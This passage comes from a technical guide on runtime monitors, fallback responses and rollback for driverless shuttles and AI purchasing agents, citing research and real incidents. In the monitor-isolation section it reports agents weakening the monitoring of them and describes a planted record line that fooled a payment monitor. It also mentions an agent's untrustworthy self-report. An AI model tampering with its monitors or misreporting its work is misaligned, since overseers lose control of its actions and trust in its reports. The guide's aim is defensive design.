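At 10 m/s, with a delay of 0.5 s and braking at 4 m/s², the shuttle travels 5 m before it starts to brake and another 100 / 8 = 12.5 m before it stops. The monitor must therefore switch to the backup 17.5 m before the boundary.

| Condition | Distance during the delay | Braking distance | Switching distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 m/s, braking at 4 m/s² | 5.0 m | 12.5 m | 17.5 m |
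| 5 m/s, braking at 4 m/s² | 2.5 m | 3.1 m | 5.6 m |
| 10 m/s, wet road that allows 3 m/s² | 5.0 m | 16.7 m | 21.7 m |
| 10 m/s, accelerating at 2 m/s² during the delay | 5.3 m | 15.1 m | 20.4 m |

The last row is there because the driving software is untrusted and might break the 10 m/s rule by accelerating during the half-second before the backup responds. The 17.5 m figure is safe only if a separate device, such as a motor limiter, holds the shuttle to 10 m/s or less. The 0.5 s must also include the time between the monitor's checks. If it checks ten times a second, the shuttle can travel a metre past the switching distance before the monitor detects it.

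The makers must then decide when the driving software gets control back. An "unlatched" system returns it as soon as the danger has passed, while a "latched" one waits for a separate condition. Suppose the brakes respond immediately instead of after 0.5 s. By the time the shuttle has slowed to 9 m/s, it has 15.1 m left and needs only 14.6 m, so an unlatched system would return control. If the driving software then accelerated, the backup would have to brake again, and passengers would feel every switch. A latched system could keep braking until the shuttle has stopped and an operator has looked at the problem.

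Another option is to adjust the driving software's commands instead of replacing them. Hobbs and colleagues describe filters that continuously calculate the safe command closest to the original. Ten metres from the boundary, the same formula allows at most 7.2 m/s. A filter could slow the shuttle gradually to stay within this limit, which is more comfortable than a sudden switch but takes more computing.

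The backup doesn't always need to be verified in advance. In *Black-Box Simplex*, a variant of the architecture, software checks each manoeuvre the backup proposes before relying on it. If the backup later fails to find a safe manoeuvre, the system carries out the last one that passed. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, proved this arrangement safe and used it to prevent collisions in groups of simulated F-16s whose neural-network controllers sometimes produced unsafe commands.

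### AgentSpec: checking an agent's actions

A purchasing agent has no braking distance, because the software that carries out its tool calls can simply refuse one. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, built a small language for rules that work this way. Each rule has a trigger, which is the event that activates it, one or more predicates, which are conditions to check, and an enforcement, which is what happens if all the conditions hold. A rule for the purchasing agent might look like this:

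```
rule @large_payment
trigger pay_invoice
check
    over_5000
    !approval_on_record
enforce stop
end
```

When the agent proposes a payment, AgentSpec pauses the payment and evaluates both predicates. (The exclamation mark means "not".) A developer has to write the code for each predicate, such as code that looks up an approval. If the sum is over $5,000 and there is no approval, AgentSpec ends the task before any money moves. It can instead ask a person to decide, run a predefined action, or ask the language model to reconsider. Asking the model is the weakest option because it returns the decision to the component that proposed the payment.

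Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec in three domains, first with rules they wrote by hand and then with rules that OpenAI's o1 model wrote.

| Domain | Handwritten rules | Rules written by o1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running code | Flagged 333 of the 422 programs that the agent tried to run | Stopped 87% of risky code |
| Robot doing household tasks | Reduced completed hazardous tasks to zero in all ten categories, from as much as 79% | Stopped 96% of hazardous cases |
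| Driving | Kept the vehicle within the law in all eight scenarios | Kept it within the law in five of eight |

For code, Wang and colleagues report a success rate of over 90%, although the rules flagged only 333 of 422 programs, or 79%. The difference comes mostly from two categories in which the agent wrote 58 programs without the flaw that the instructions asked for, so the rules had nothing to flag. Excluding those programs, the rules flagged 333 of 364, or 91%. People who inspected the flagged programs found some of them harmless, including all 24 in a category about loading stored data unsafely. Every instruction was risky, so the test doesn't measure how often the same rules would interrupt ordinary programming.

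The robot test did include safe tasks, and the share that the robot completed fell only slightly, from 58.6% to 54.3%. The figures for o1's rules are harder to interpret because two of them conflict. Wang and colleagues report that the rules stopped 95.56% of hazardous cases, but they also report a recall of 70.96%, and recall normally means the share of hazardous cases stopped. They also give 95.56% as the rules' precision, meaning the share of alarms that were correct.

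Some of o1's rules were also too broad. One rule banned all pouring to prevent damage from spilled liquids, but this would also stop the robot from watering a plant. One driving rule made the vehicle stop suddenly for any obstacle within five metres. A person should therefore test generated rules on harmless cases before using them.

Evaluating AgentSpec's predicates took less than 3 milliseconds on average, a small delay given that the code agent took about 25 seconds per task. A more serious limitation is that AgentSpec's rules mostly concern the agent's next action, which helps explain why it detected fewer multi-step violations than VIGIL.

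### How often monitors raise false alarms

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, wrote five general rules and measured how well they work across many kinds of task. The rules forbid an agent to delete something, disable a protection, move money, send information out or change a device's settings without earlier approval. A monitor checked existing records of agents' work against these rules. In AgentDojo runs by OpenAI's older GPT-4o model, it flagged 70.1% of successful attacks, but also 36 of the 123 harmless runs (29.3%). Because there were so few harmless runs, the 95% confidence interval for that last figure is wide, from 22.0% to 37.8%.

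The logic was working correctly. Four different monitoring programs gave identical results on another set of attacks. The false alarms occurred because AgentDojo's agents receive one message from the user and then work alone, so nobody can approve anything. Every rule of the form "no payment without approval" therefore prohibited all payments. In the banking tasks, where payments are routine, at least one rule fired on 79.2% of harmless runs.

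When Kekatos and colleagues narrowed the payment rule to flag only payments to recipients absent from the account's earlier records, its false alarms fell from 44% to 24% of harmless banking runs, but detection also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. Checking for real approvals might reduce false alarms further. In τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, just over half of the runs contained a user's explicit permission before the agent changed anything. The purchasing agent's approval system would record explicit permission for every large payment, so 29.3% is probably a poor estimate of its false-alarm rate.

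A monitor can also raise false alarms by reacting to changes that don't affect the action. Suppose the agent reads a supplier's record and prepares a payment, and somebody edits the record before the payment goes through. The payment should stop if the edit revoked an approval, but it can continue if the edit corrected a phone number. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared three "commit guards", which make a final check as an action takes effect. The tests used database operations with 1,600 harmless changes.

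| What the guard checks | Harmless changes that led it to block the action | Extra hazards stopped, out of five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether anything in the system has changed | 100% | 3 |
| Whether the record has changed | 80% | 3 |
| Whether the conditions for the action still hold | 0% | 0 |

All three guards prevented every unsafe action that the written conditions covered, but the five extra hazards were outside those conditions. In one of them, an approval expired after the agent had read it, and no condition required a check for expiry. The most precise guard missed all five, while the cruder guards stopped three because they reacted to any change. The 80% figure also depends on the mix of harmless changes that Zheng and colleagues chose for the test. A finance team could use the precise guard for routine payments and a cruder one for unusually large payments, where a needless delay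 does less harm than a mistake.

The check also has to be part of the action. Zheng and colleagues tested a check followed immediately by the action, with the change timed to arrive between them. 45.5% of decisions led to an unsafe result, the same as with no check at all. For the purchasing agent, the payment service should check the approval and make the payment as one indivisible operation.

### Why most alarms can be false

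As the VIGIL example showed, most alarms can be false when breaches are rare, and the share of false alarms grows as breaches become rarer. Suppose 10 of 10,000 runs (0.1%) break a rule, and the monitor catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. About 200 of its roughly 210 alarms would then be false.

| Runs | Number | Alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Break a rule | 10 | 9.5 |
| Comply | 9,990 | 199.8 |
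| Total | 10,000 | 209.3 |

Only 9.5 of the 209.3 alarms are real, or about 1 in 22. Catching every breach would raise this only to 1 in 21, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.2% would raise it to about 1 in 3. At the rates Kekatos and colleagues found on AgentDojo, about 1 alarm in 420 would be real. They consider their general rules suitable for choosing runs for a person to review, but not for blocking actions automatically.

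Whether one real breach in 22 alarms is acceptable depends on what happens after each alarm. If the purchasing agent makes 200 purchases a week, 10,000 runs take 50 weeks and the monitor raises about four alarms a week. A clerk can easily check four payments a week to find a real breach about every five weeks. The same rate would be intolerable if every alarm made the shuttle brake hard with passengers standing.

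A second check can remove many of the false alarms. If it has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently, it passes on about 9 real alarms and 4 false ones. Independence is a strong assumption, because two language models might both mistake the same unusual but legitimate invoice for fraud, and the second check would then add little.

People also stop using a monitor that interrupts them without good reason. One pilot told researchers studying Auto GCAS that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to switch it off. Its developers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions". To find out what pilots would regard as interference, they asked pilots to dive towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. They designed the system to wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained before the last possible moment to recover.

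### Keeping the monitor out of the system's reach

A monitor offers little protection if the system it watches can change it. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the company's monitoring of them. An agent can do this without hostile intent. If a monitor keeps blocking its task and the agent can edit the monitor's settings, doing so may look like an ordinary way to finish the job.

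*Certified Control* treats a monitor as trustworthy only if its designers isolate it properly. In physical systems this can mean separate hardware. *S3A* (2012) describes a version of Simplex that runs the backup controller and the switch on a different processor from the main controller, so that a fault or malicious program on one processor doesn't automatically affect the other. The shuttle's monitor also needs its own position sensor. If it shares one with the driving software and the sensor is wrong by 20 m, both will place the shuttle inside the boundary after it has crossed.

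For the purchasing agent, the operator can run the monitor under a separate account and store its rules where the agent has no permission to write. The software that carries out tool calls should record the trace, because an agent that writes its own trace can leave things out. AgentSpec checks actions from within the framework that runs the agent, so an operator who uses it with an agent that can execute code should make sure the code can't reach the rules or the checking program.

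The facts the monitor relies on need the same protection. Kekatos and colleagues tested their rule about unfamiliar recipients by adding one line to what the agent read, formatted to look like an existing entry for the attacker. The line made the monitor accept 94% of the banking payments it had previously flagged. They then changed the rule to trust a recipient only if the name appeared in the result of a lookup the agent had actually made. After this change, the planted line had no effect, and the rule flagged the same attacks and harmless runs as before. An attacker who controlled the lookup tool could still get past the rule.

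An agent can also supply wrong facts by mistake. Zheng and colleagues let the language model supply the version number of the record it had read. Some models often gave the wrong number. Occasionally that number matched the record's new version, and the guard then allowed an unsafe change, which happened in 4.9% of decisions. When the surrounding software recorded the version instead, no unsafe changes occurred.

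Finally, the specification has to state what happens when the monitor fails. A common technique is a "heartbeat", a signal that the monitor sends at regular intervals to show that it is working. If the heartbeat from the purchasing agent's monitor stops, the payment service should refuse large payments until it resumes, since a late payment is usually easier to correct than a wrong one. Auto GCAS instead stops intervening when a system it depends on fails, because faulty navigation data could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, and there is normally a conscious pilot who can fly without it.

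## Choosing a safe response when a condition fails

When a monitor flags an invoice, the payment service can hold that one payment or shut the purchasing agent down. Both stop the payment, but a shutdown also delays every other order. The right choice depends on how serious the breach is, how soon it will do harm, and what damage an interruption would do.

| Response | What happens | When it suits |
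| --- | --- | --- |
| Warn | The system carries on and somebody gets a message | The breach is minor, or any harm is days away |
| Narrow permissions | The system loses some tools, or has to drive more slowly | One activity is suspect and the rest is sound |
| Pause | The system waits and keeps its work | Waiting is cheap and the doubt may soon clear |
| Ask a person | Somebody decides what happens next | The question needs judgement and there is time for an answer |
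| Fall back | The system switches to a simpler behaviour | It cannot continue normally, but halting at once would be dangerous |
| Stop | The system ends the activity | Any further action could add to the harm |
| Roll back | The operator or the software reverses an action, or reinstates an earlier version | The harm has already happened, or the current version keeps causing it |

An operator can combine these. For example, the payment service can hold an invoice at once and then ask a clerk about it.

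### Weighing an alarm against an interruption

Because many alarms are false, a response has to be worth its cost even when nothing is wrong. Let p be the chance that an alarm is real, H the harm that the response would prevent, and C the cost of interrupting the system needlessly. The response is worthwhile if:

> p·H > (1 − p)·C

In the earlier example, about 1 alarm in 22 was real, so H must be more than 21 times C. Suppose the flagged invoice is for $3,000. Holding it costs perhaps $10 of a clerk's time, and 21 × $10 is $210, so the payment service should hold it. Shutting the agent down for a day might cost $2,000 in delayed work, so a shutdown would be worthwhile only if it prevented more than $42,000 of harm when the alarm was real.

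The formula assumes that the response works and does no damage itself. It also requires estimates of p and H, which are often poor for rare accidents. It is still useful for comparing two responses to the same alarm, because the less disruptive one is usually better if both prevent the harm.

The response also has to take effect in time. A payment can wait until its due date, but the shuttle travels 10 m every second.

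### Six interventions for software agents

Most permission systems can only allow or deny a request. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes six other outcomes. For the purchasing agent, they might work like this:

- **Pause:** the agent suspends an order while a clerk reads an odd email from the supplier.
- **Escalate:** a manager decides whether to pay a $6,000 invoice.
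- **Narrow:** the agent loses its payment tool for the rest of the session but can still draft orders.
- **Modify:** the software replaces the delivery address in an order with the one on file.
- **Defer:** a payment waits until the warehouse records the delivery.
- **Rollback:** the software restores a supplier's record that the agent overwrote.

One part of the architecture, the "reasoning plane", chooses the outcome based on who delegated the task to the agent and what the agent has already done in the session. For example, if the agent has read one supplier's confidential bid, the reasoning plane could forbid it to email a rival supplier, even though it is normally allowed to email both. Four other planes then carry out the decision through the organisation's existing controls on networks, identities, devices and data.

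Tallam argues that the reasoning plane can intervene at every meaningful point in an agent's work, from forming a plan to writing the audit record, but says the arguments for this are structural and not formal proofs. Tallam tested the core of the decision software, which took less than ten microseconds per decision, but not the whole system with a working agent. The list has no separate entry for compensation, so an operator who adopts it should add one.

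The architecture "fails closed", meaning an action goes ahead only if every control involved confirms it. This is a sensible default for payments, but a moving vehicle has no equivalent, because a shuttle that receives no further commands keeps moving.

### The minimal risk manoeuvre in EU law

EU law specifies the main fallback for driverless vehicles, called the minimal risk manoeuvre. The European Commission sets out the rules for it in Annex II, point 5 of Regulation 2022/1426.

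During the manoeuvre, the vehicle slows to a standstill while aiming to brake no harder than 4.0 m/s², though it may brake harder if the driving system or the vehicle has a severe failure. Braking at 4.0 m/s², the shuttle would take 2.5 seconds to stop from 10 m/s. This limit applies to planned stops. The following-distance rule also uses 4 m/s², but as the minimum braking the shuttle must apply when it gets too close. The two rules don't conflict because the regulation covers emergency braking to avoid a collision separately and sets no upper limit for it.

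If passengers stand or travel without seat belts, a gentler limit of 2.4 m/s² applies to the combined sideways and lengthways acceleration in normal driving, unless traffic rules require otherwise. If the shuttle is leaving service because of rain, its makers could use this limit for the final stop too, which would lengthen the stop from 12.5 m to about 21 m.

The vehicle has to stop in "the safest possible place", given the surrounding traffic and the road. Point 5 gives no way to compare places, so the shuttle's makers should mark suitable ones on its map. If these are up to 300 m apart and the shuttle drives at 5 m/s, it may need a minute to reach one. That delay is acceptable when the rain gauge reads 8 mm/h but not when the brakes are failing.

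The vehicle must also signal its intention to passengers and other road users, for example with hazard lights. The regulation's definitions let an operator ask a stopped vehicle to move to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h. Point 5 requires the vehicle to stay in its minimal risk condition until self-checks or an operator confirm that the cause has gone. It contains no exception for this move, so the shuttle's specification should state who may order the move and what they must check first.

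### The Cruise collision

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, used a graded set of responses to malfunctions. The engineering consultancy Exponent listed them in an investigation report that Cruise (2024) commissioned and released.

| Level | Malfunction | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Harmless | Continues until the end of the shift |
| 2 | Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes the trip, under stricter limits if needed, and returns for repair |
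| 3 | Fault that puts its ability to drive at risk | Pulls over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slows gradually and steers clear of places such as junctions |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

The less the car can still do, the simpler its response, even if that means stopping in a worse place. But the levels apply only when the car detects a malfunction, and Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that contributed to Cruise's most serious accident.

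On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), ran over her and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. Within a tenth of a second it started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h).

Cruise's software chose its response to a collision partly by where the impact occurred. In this case the car should have made an emergency stop and stayed in place. But just before the impact, the laser sensors could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, and the software wrongly located her beside the car. It therefore chose the response for a less severe side collision, which was to pull over into the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but a map error kept the software from detecting this. The car stopped only after the software detected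 that one rear wheel was turning differently from the others.

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) covered 950 driving systems. Cruise said the updated software would have kept the car where it was.

The software's mistake was especially dangerous because pulling over with somebody underneath the car can kill them, whereas staying put unnecessarily after a side collision only blocks a lane for a while. The software should therefore have required near certainty that nobody was under the car before moving it.

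Waiting for a person could have provided that certainty. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. If the car had stayed still for about three more seconds, they would have had a live view before it moved. Koopman argues that a brief wait for remote help is justified after any detected collision, even if the public is pressing the company to keep traffic moving.

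The EU regulation, which did not apply in San Francisco, appears to leave the same gap. After an accident, the vehicle must aim to stop and to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. It doesn't need confirmation that it is safe until it is about to resume *normal* operation. Pulling over can be a minimal risk manoeuvre, so a car could pull over after a collision, as the Cruise car did, without waiting for confirmation. The shuttle's specification should forbid any movement after a collision until a person has checked around and underneath the vehicle.

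### The San Francisco blackout

Staying put can also do harm. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have designed its cars to move quickly after a collision partly because of criticism that stranded robotaxis were blocking traffic. Two years later, another company's stranded cars caused serious traffic blockages.

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes send a request for a person to confirm it is safe to go. So many requests came in at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road. Fortune (2025) reported that some stopped in the middle of junctions, forcing other drivers to swerve around them.

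City officials counted nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes in Waymo's data, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, describes these as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Waymo told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 of its cars entered the affected area, so some must have stopped more than once. SFCTA also reports that people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times. The stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

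Asking for confirmation is a cautious response for one car at one dark signal. It failed here because the same event affected hundreds of cars at once. Waymo has since given its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue for confirmation, but it also removes some human checks, so Waymo needs evidence that the cars cross safely without them. A specification can also limit how many vehicles in the fleet may be waiting for help at once. When that limit is reached, the rest should park somewhere safe before they need help too. Waymo told its cars to pull over and park only after many had stalled.

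A legal definition could rule out the worst stopping places. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, wants SAE International to add a minimum standard to its definition of a minimal risk condition. Without one, a manufacturer might argue that a car standing in a busy junction meets the definition because it is stable and stopped.

A system also needs enough energy to complete its fallback. Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco on 4 July 2026. The shuttle should leave service while it still has enough charge to reach a safe stopping place, with some to spare for traffic jams.

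### How long a person needs to take over

A person can help only if they can respond in time. In the Cruise investigation, Exponent summarised earlier measurements of driver reaction times. Attentive drivers take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds on average to respond to a hazard they expect, and about 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected one at night. These people were already driving, but someone taking over from an automated system must first work out where the vehicle is and what is wrong, so they will probably need longer.

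The table shows what such delays would mean for the shuttle at 10 m/s, if it then brakes at 4 m/s².

| Who or what responds | Delay | Distance before braking | Total distance to stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The shuttle's backup controller | 0.5 s | 5 m | 17.5 m |
| A driver who expects the hazard | 1.1–1.6 s | 11–16 m | 23.5–28.5 m |
| A driver surprised at night | 2–3 s | 20–30 m | 32.5–42.5 m |
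| A remote operator who needs 5 s just to connect | At least 5 s | At least 50 m | At least 62.5 m |

The five seconds come from a single incident, the Cruise collision, and other connections may be faster or slower. Even so, a remote operator is too slow to prevent most collisions, so the shuttle has to stop by itself. The operator can then decide what it does next. The EU regulation divides the work similarly. A remote operator may order a minimal risk manoeuvre, or confirm a manoeuvre that the stationary vehicle proposes, but may not drive the vehicle.

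Even after a vehicle has stopped, help can take a long time to arrive. During the blackout, emergency workers once spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo, and dispatchers called its hotline 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote operators it has for each car.

The number of vehicles per operator matters most when many vehicles need help at the same time. If one operator looks after 30 shuttles and each request takes two minutes, an occasional request gets an answer almost immediately. If a power cut makes all 30 shuttles send requests at once, the last request waits 58 minutes before the operator looks at it. The makers should test the response with every vehicle sending a request at once.

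The purchasing agent has the same problem over a longer timescale. A manager may be on holiday when a $6,000 invoice arrives, so every request for approval needs a deadline, a second person to ask, and a default if neither replies. For a payment, the default should be not to pay, because silence should never count as approval.

### Responses for the shuttle and the purchasing agent

Each row below lists an immediate response that doesn't depend on a person being available, and what has to happen before normal work resumes.

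| System | Condition | Immediate response | Before normal work resumes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shuttle | A spare sensor fails | Warns the operator and finishes the shift | A technician replaces the sensor |
| Shuttle | The rain gauge reads 8 mm/h or more, or gives no reading | Drives at up to 5 m/s to the next safe stopping place | The gauge reads below 6 mm/h and the shuttle passes its self-checks |
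| Shuttle | It reaches the switching distance before the end of its route | The backup controller brakes to a standstill | The operator finds out why the driving software did not stop |
| Shuttle | The brakes lose power | Stops as soon as it can with the braking that remains, with hazard lights on | A technician repairs and tests the brakes |
| Shuttle | It detects any collision | Stops and stays still, and alerts the operator | A person checks around and underneath it |
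| Shuttle | More than three shuttles are waiting for remote help | The others park at their next safe stopping places | The operator clears the queue and releases them one at a time |
| Purchasing agent | Spending with a supplier reaches 80% of its weekly limit | Warns the finance team and carries on | No interruption |
| Purchasing agent | An invoice has new bank details | Holds that payment and continues with other work | A clerk confirms the details by calling a number already on file |
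| Purchasing agent | A purchase above $5,000 has no approval | The payment service refuses it, and the agent asks a manager, then a second one after a working day | A manager approves that invoice and sum |
| Purchasing agent | It pays the same invoice twice | Loses its payment tool but can still draft orders | The finance team recovers the money and decides whether to reinstate the previous version |
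| Purchasing agent | It changes a record it has no authority to change | The software stops the agent and preserves the trace | The finance team restores the record and removes the excess permission |

Two rows can apply at once, so the specification also needs an order of priority. If the shuttle hits something in heavy rain, the rain rule requires it to drive to a safe stopping place and the collision rule requires it to stay still. The collision rule should take priority, because the shuttle cannot confirm that nobody is underneath.

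## Specifying how actions are undone

If the purchasing agent changes a supplier's record without authority, the finance team has to restore it. A complete rollback condition specifies in advance which copy to restore, what to do about any payment the agent has since made using the changed details, and when the agent may resume work.

### The parts of a rollback condition

A rollback condition has seven parts. The entries below are for the changed record.

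| Part | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Trigger | The trace shows an edit to a supplier's record that nobody on the finance team requested |
| Actions covered | The edit, and every order or payment that relied on it |
| State to return to | The edited fields as they were just before the edit, with any later corrections by people left in place |
| Deadline | 15 minutes for the record, and the end of the working day for any payment |
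| Who or what decides | The software restores the record, and a clerk decides what to do about payments |
| How success is checked | The fields match the saved copy, and the bank shows that no money went to the changed account or that it has come back |
| When work may resume | The finance team has removed the agent's permission to edit records, and a test edit fails |

The second part is easy to write too narrowly. If the agent changes the bank details at 10:00 and pays a $3,000 invoice at 10:30, restoring the details at 11:00 doesn't recover the money. The third part can be too broad. If a clerk corrected the supplier's phone number at 10:45, restoring the whole record would delete the correction. The restored state should also never include the trace, because reverting the trace would erase the evidence of what the agent did.

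The deadline depends on what would make the damage worse or the repair impossible. In the case of the record, that is the next payment to the supplier, which could be minutes away. Success has to be checked in the system that holds the data or the money, because the agent's own report is not enough, as the Replit incident showed.

### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

An action is reversible if the operator can restore the earlier state exactly, for example by replacing a changed record with a saved copy. It is compensable if a later action can offset its effect without erasing it. A refund returns the money, for example, but both payments stay on the bank statement and the supplier may keep a fee. An action is irreversible if nothing the operator does later can undo or offset its main effect, as when the system sends a confidential email and somebody reads it.

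An action's reversibility class can change with time. An email held in an outbox for ten minutes is reversible only during that time. The class can also depend on how the action is carried out, as with the PocketOS deletion. The specification should therefore list each tool's class and when that class expires.

In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) built software that uses a similar classification to manage an agent's tool calls. The software holds back any effect that can wait. If the task succeeds, it releases what it held, accepts the reversible effects as final and lets the irreversible ones go ahead. If the task fails, it discards what it still holds and compensates for the reversible effects where possible. "Reversible" here includes actions that need compensation, so an operator would have to record the cost of a refund separately. The protection also covers only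 correctly classified actions. If a developer marks the email tool as reversible, the software may send an email it should have held.

### Checkpoints

Checkpoints are the usual way to undo reversible actions. If the software saves one every 30 minutes, restoring the latest can lose up to 30 minutes of good work. A log can reduce the loss. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* describes systems that record every event whose outcome they can't predict, then replay the events in their original order to recreate the state just before a failure. A language model's answer is one of these events, so the log has to contain the answer itself, because the model may answer differently during the replay.

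Adding checkpoints helps only if they save working states. SE-ML's *Rollback & Reversibility*, a guide for developers who use coding agents, gives the example of an agent that renames a function and then updates the 12 places that call it. Restoring a checkpoint saved between those two steps would bring back a broken program, because the calls still use the old name. SE-ML recommends starting from a version that passes its tests, saving a checkpoint after each complete unit of work, and periodically testing the rollback procedure.

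In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how much checkpoints help an agent with long engineering tasks. Their system saves a checkpoint each time the language model makes a decision. Each checkpoint contains the files in the agent's workspace and the agent's context, which is the text the model works from. An agent that is stuck can choose an earlier checkpoint and write a note about what went wrong. The system then restores the files and context together and adds the note.

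The main test had 82 tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements. After each submission, the agent learned which requirement it had failed first, and a run ended if it failed the same one five times in a row. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4 model, the agent completed 62.2% of the tasks without AgentRewind and 87.8% with it. Zhuang and colleagues also restarted each of 50 failed runs from identical copies, once with rewinding and once without. The agent completed 15 of them with rewinding and 4 by continuing without it.

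They then removed one part of the system at a time.

| Version | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- |
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Without restoring the context | 65.9% |
| Without the note | 51.2% |
| Without restoring the files | 43.9% |

Restoring the agent's context without restoring the files was worse than not rewinding at all. The agent then had no record of changes that were still in the files. The purchasing agent would have the same problem if its operator restored its memory to 10:00 but left the ordering system as it was at 11:00.

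One task included six deliberately faulty files that the agent had to preserve. The agent ran a program with the wrong setting and overwrote them. Without rewinding, it made new faulty files that didn't match the originals. Restarting the task restored the originals but lost the agent's finished repairs, and none of 26 restarts met every requirement. With AgentRewind, the agent went back to just before the mistake, kept the repairs and completed the task.

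The gain may be smaller elsewhere. Zhuang and colleagues built the benchmark themselves, and many of its tasks include operations that ordinary tools can't undo. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing benchmark, rewinding raised the success rate only from 78.7% to 83.1%. The agents in the main test also received a message whenever they had failed, but the purchasing agent gets no such message when it chooses a bad supplier. AgentRewind restores only files in the workspace, so it can't undo a network request or anything an outside service has done.

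AgentRewind lets the agent decide when to go back. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, give that decision to a separate reviewer, also a language model. The agent can only request a rollback. The reviewer also inspects the run at intervals, more often when it looks doubtful. If the reviewer approves a rollback, the system looks for the latest checkpoint that does not contain the cause of the failure. Their system improved average success by at most 6.57 percentage points over the methods they compared it with.

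Their treatment of the agent's notes is useful for any specification. The agent keeps general lessons after a rollback but has to recheck anything that depended on an undone action. For example, it can keep the note "This supplier needs a purchase-order number", but it has to check whether "We have 20 chairs on reserve" is still true.

### DART: when a restore point is valid

Restoring a checkpoint can be wrong even when the checkpoint is intact. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduling assistant that finds times when three people are free, then picks one and sends invitations. Afterwards, the first step turns out to have used an outdated calendar. The software can easily restore the first step and run it again, but the invitations have already gone out, possibly for a time that is not on the new list.

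Their system accepts a restore point only if it meets four conditions:

- **Decidable:** the software can tell exactly which run of which step failed.
- **Closed:** the step had reached an agreed finishing point and handed over complete results.
- **Separable:** restoring that point repeats work only within the failed step.
- **Controllable:** the rules for the step's outside effects permit a rollback past that point.

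When a step fails, DART also checks whether a later step has already used the failed step's results and finished, as the invitations did. If so, DART refuses the restore and reruns the whole task. Yang and colleagues treat a full rerun as always safe, but it could make the purchasing agent repeat a payment.

They compared DART with LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents, which can restore checkpoints but doesn't check whether later work depends on them. On a scheduling task where later steps had already finished, LangGraph's restore never succeeded. DART succeeded every time and typically repeated one step, which took about 1 second. Rerunning the whole task also worked, but it repeated about 25 steps and took about 33 seconds. On a navigation task, LangGraph succeeded as often as DART.

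In an audit of 47 recoveries across five kinds of task, DART allowed 35, all of them safe, and blocked 12, all necessarily. By the formula for test runs without a failure, 35 safe recoveries are compatible with an unsafe rate of up to about 8%. DART also relies on people to define and review the possible restore points in advance, and it responds only to failures that produce a visible signal, such as a timeout, so it would not respond to an order for the wrong chairs.

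### Database transactions and sagas

A database transaction is a group of changes that the database makes either completely or not at all. When the purchasing agent places an order, the company's ordering system deducts the sum from the budget and adds the order to its list in one transaction. If the system crashes between the two changes, the database discards the deduction, so the budget isn't reduced for an order that was never recorded.

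A transaction works well for changes that take a fraction of a second, but a longer one can lock other users out of the same records until it ends. If the agent's transaction stayed open for two days while a supplier confirmed the stock, other purchases from the same budget might have to wait. A transaction also covers only the databases that take part in it, and neither the supplier nor the bank will let the agent's software undo changes to their records.

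In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones. Each takes effect as soon as it finishes and has a compensating transaction that offsets it. The system guarantees that either the whole sequence finishes or compensating transactions offset the part that finished. If the third transaction fails, for example, the system compensates for the second and then the first.

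The drawback is that other people can see and act on the intermediate results. Suppose the agent reserves $4,200 of the budget and releases it an hour later. If a colleague saw the reduced budget in the meantime and cancelled the purchase of a printer, releasing the money won't reverse the cancellation.

Researchers have recently applied these ideas to whole tasks performed by software agents. In *Agentic Transaction* (2026), a task takes effect only if it meets its conditions. Otherwise, the system rolls back or compensates for the intermediate effects so that no invalid side effects remain. Compensation often falls short of this, leaving behind a fee or a confused supplier. *Cordon* (2026) guarantees a full rollback only for local data that the system can recover, and holds outside effects until it has validated the task. Once the system releases those effects, it can only compensate for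 them or keep an audit record.

### Undoing a $4,200 order

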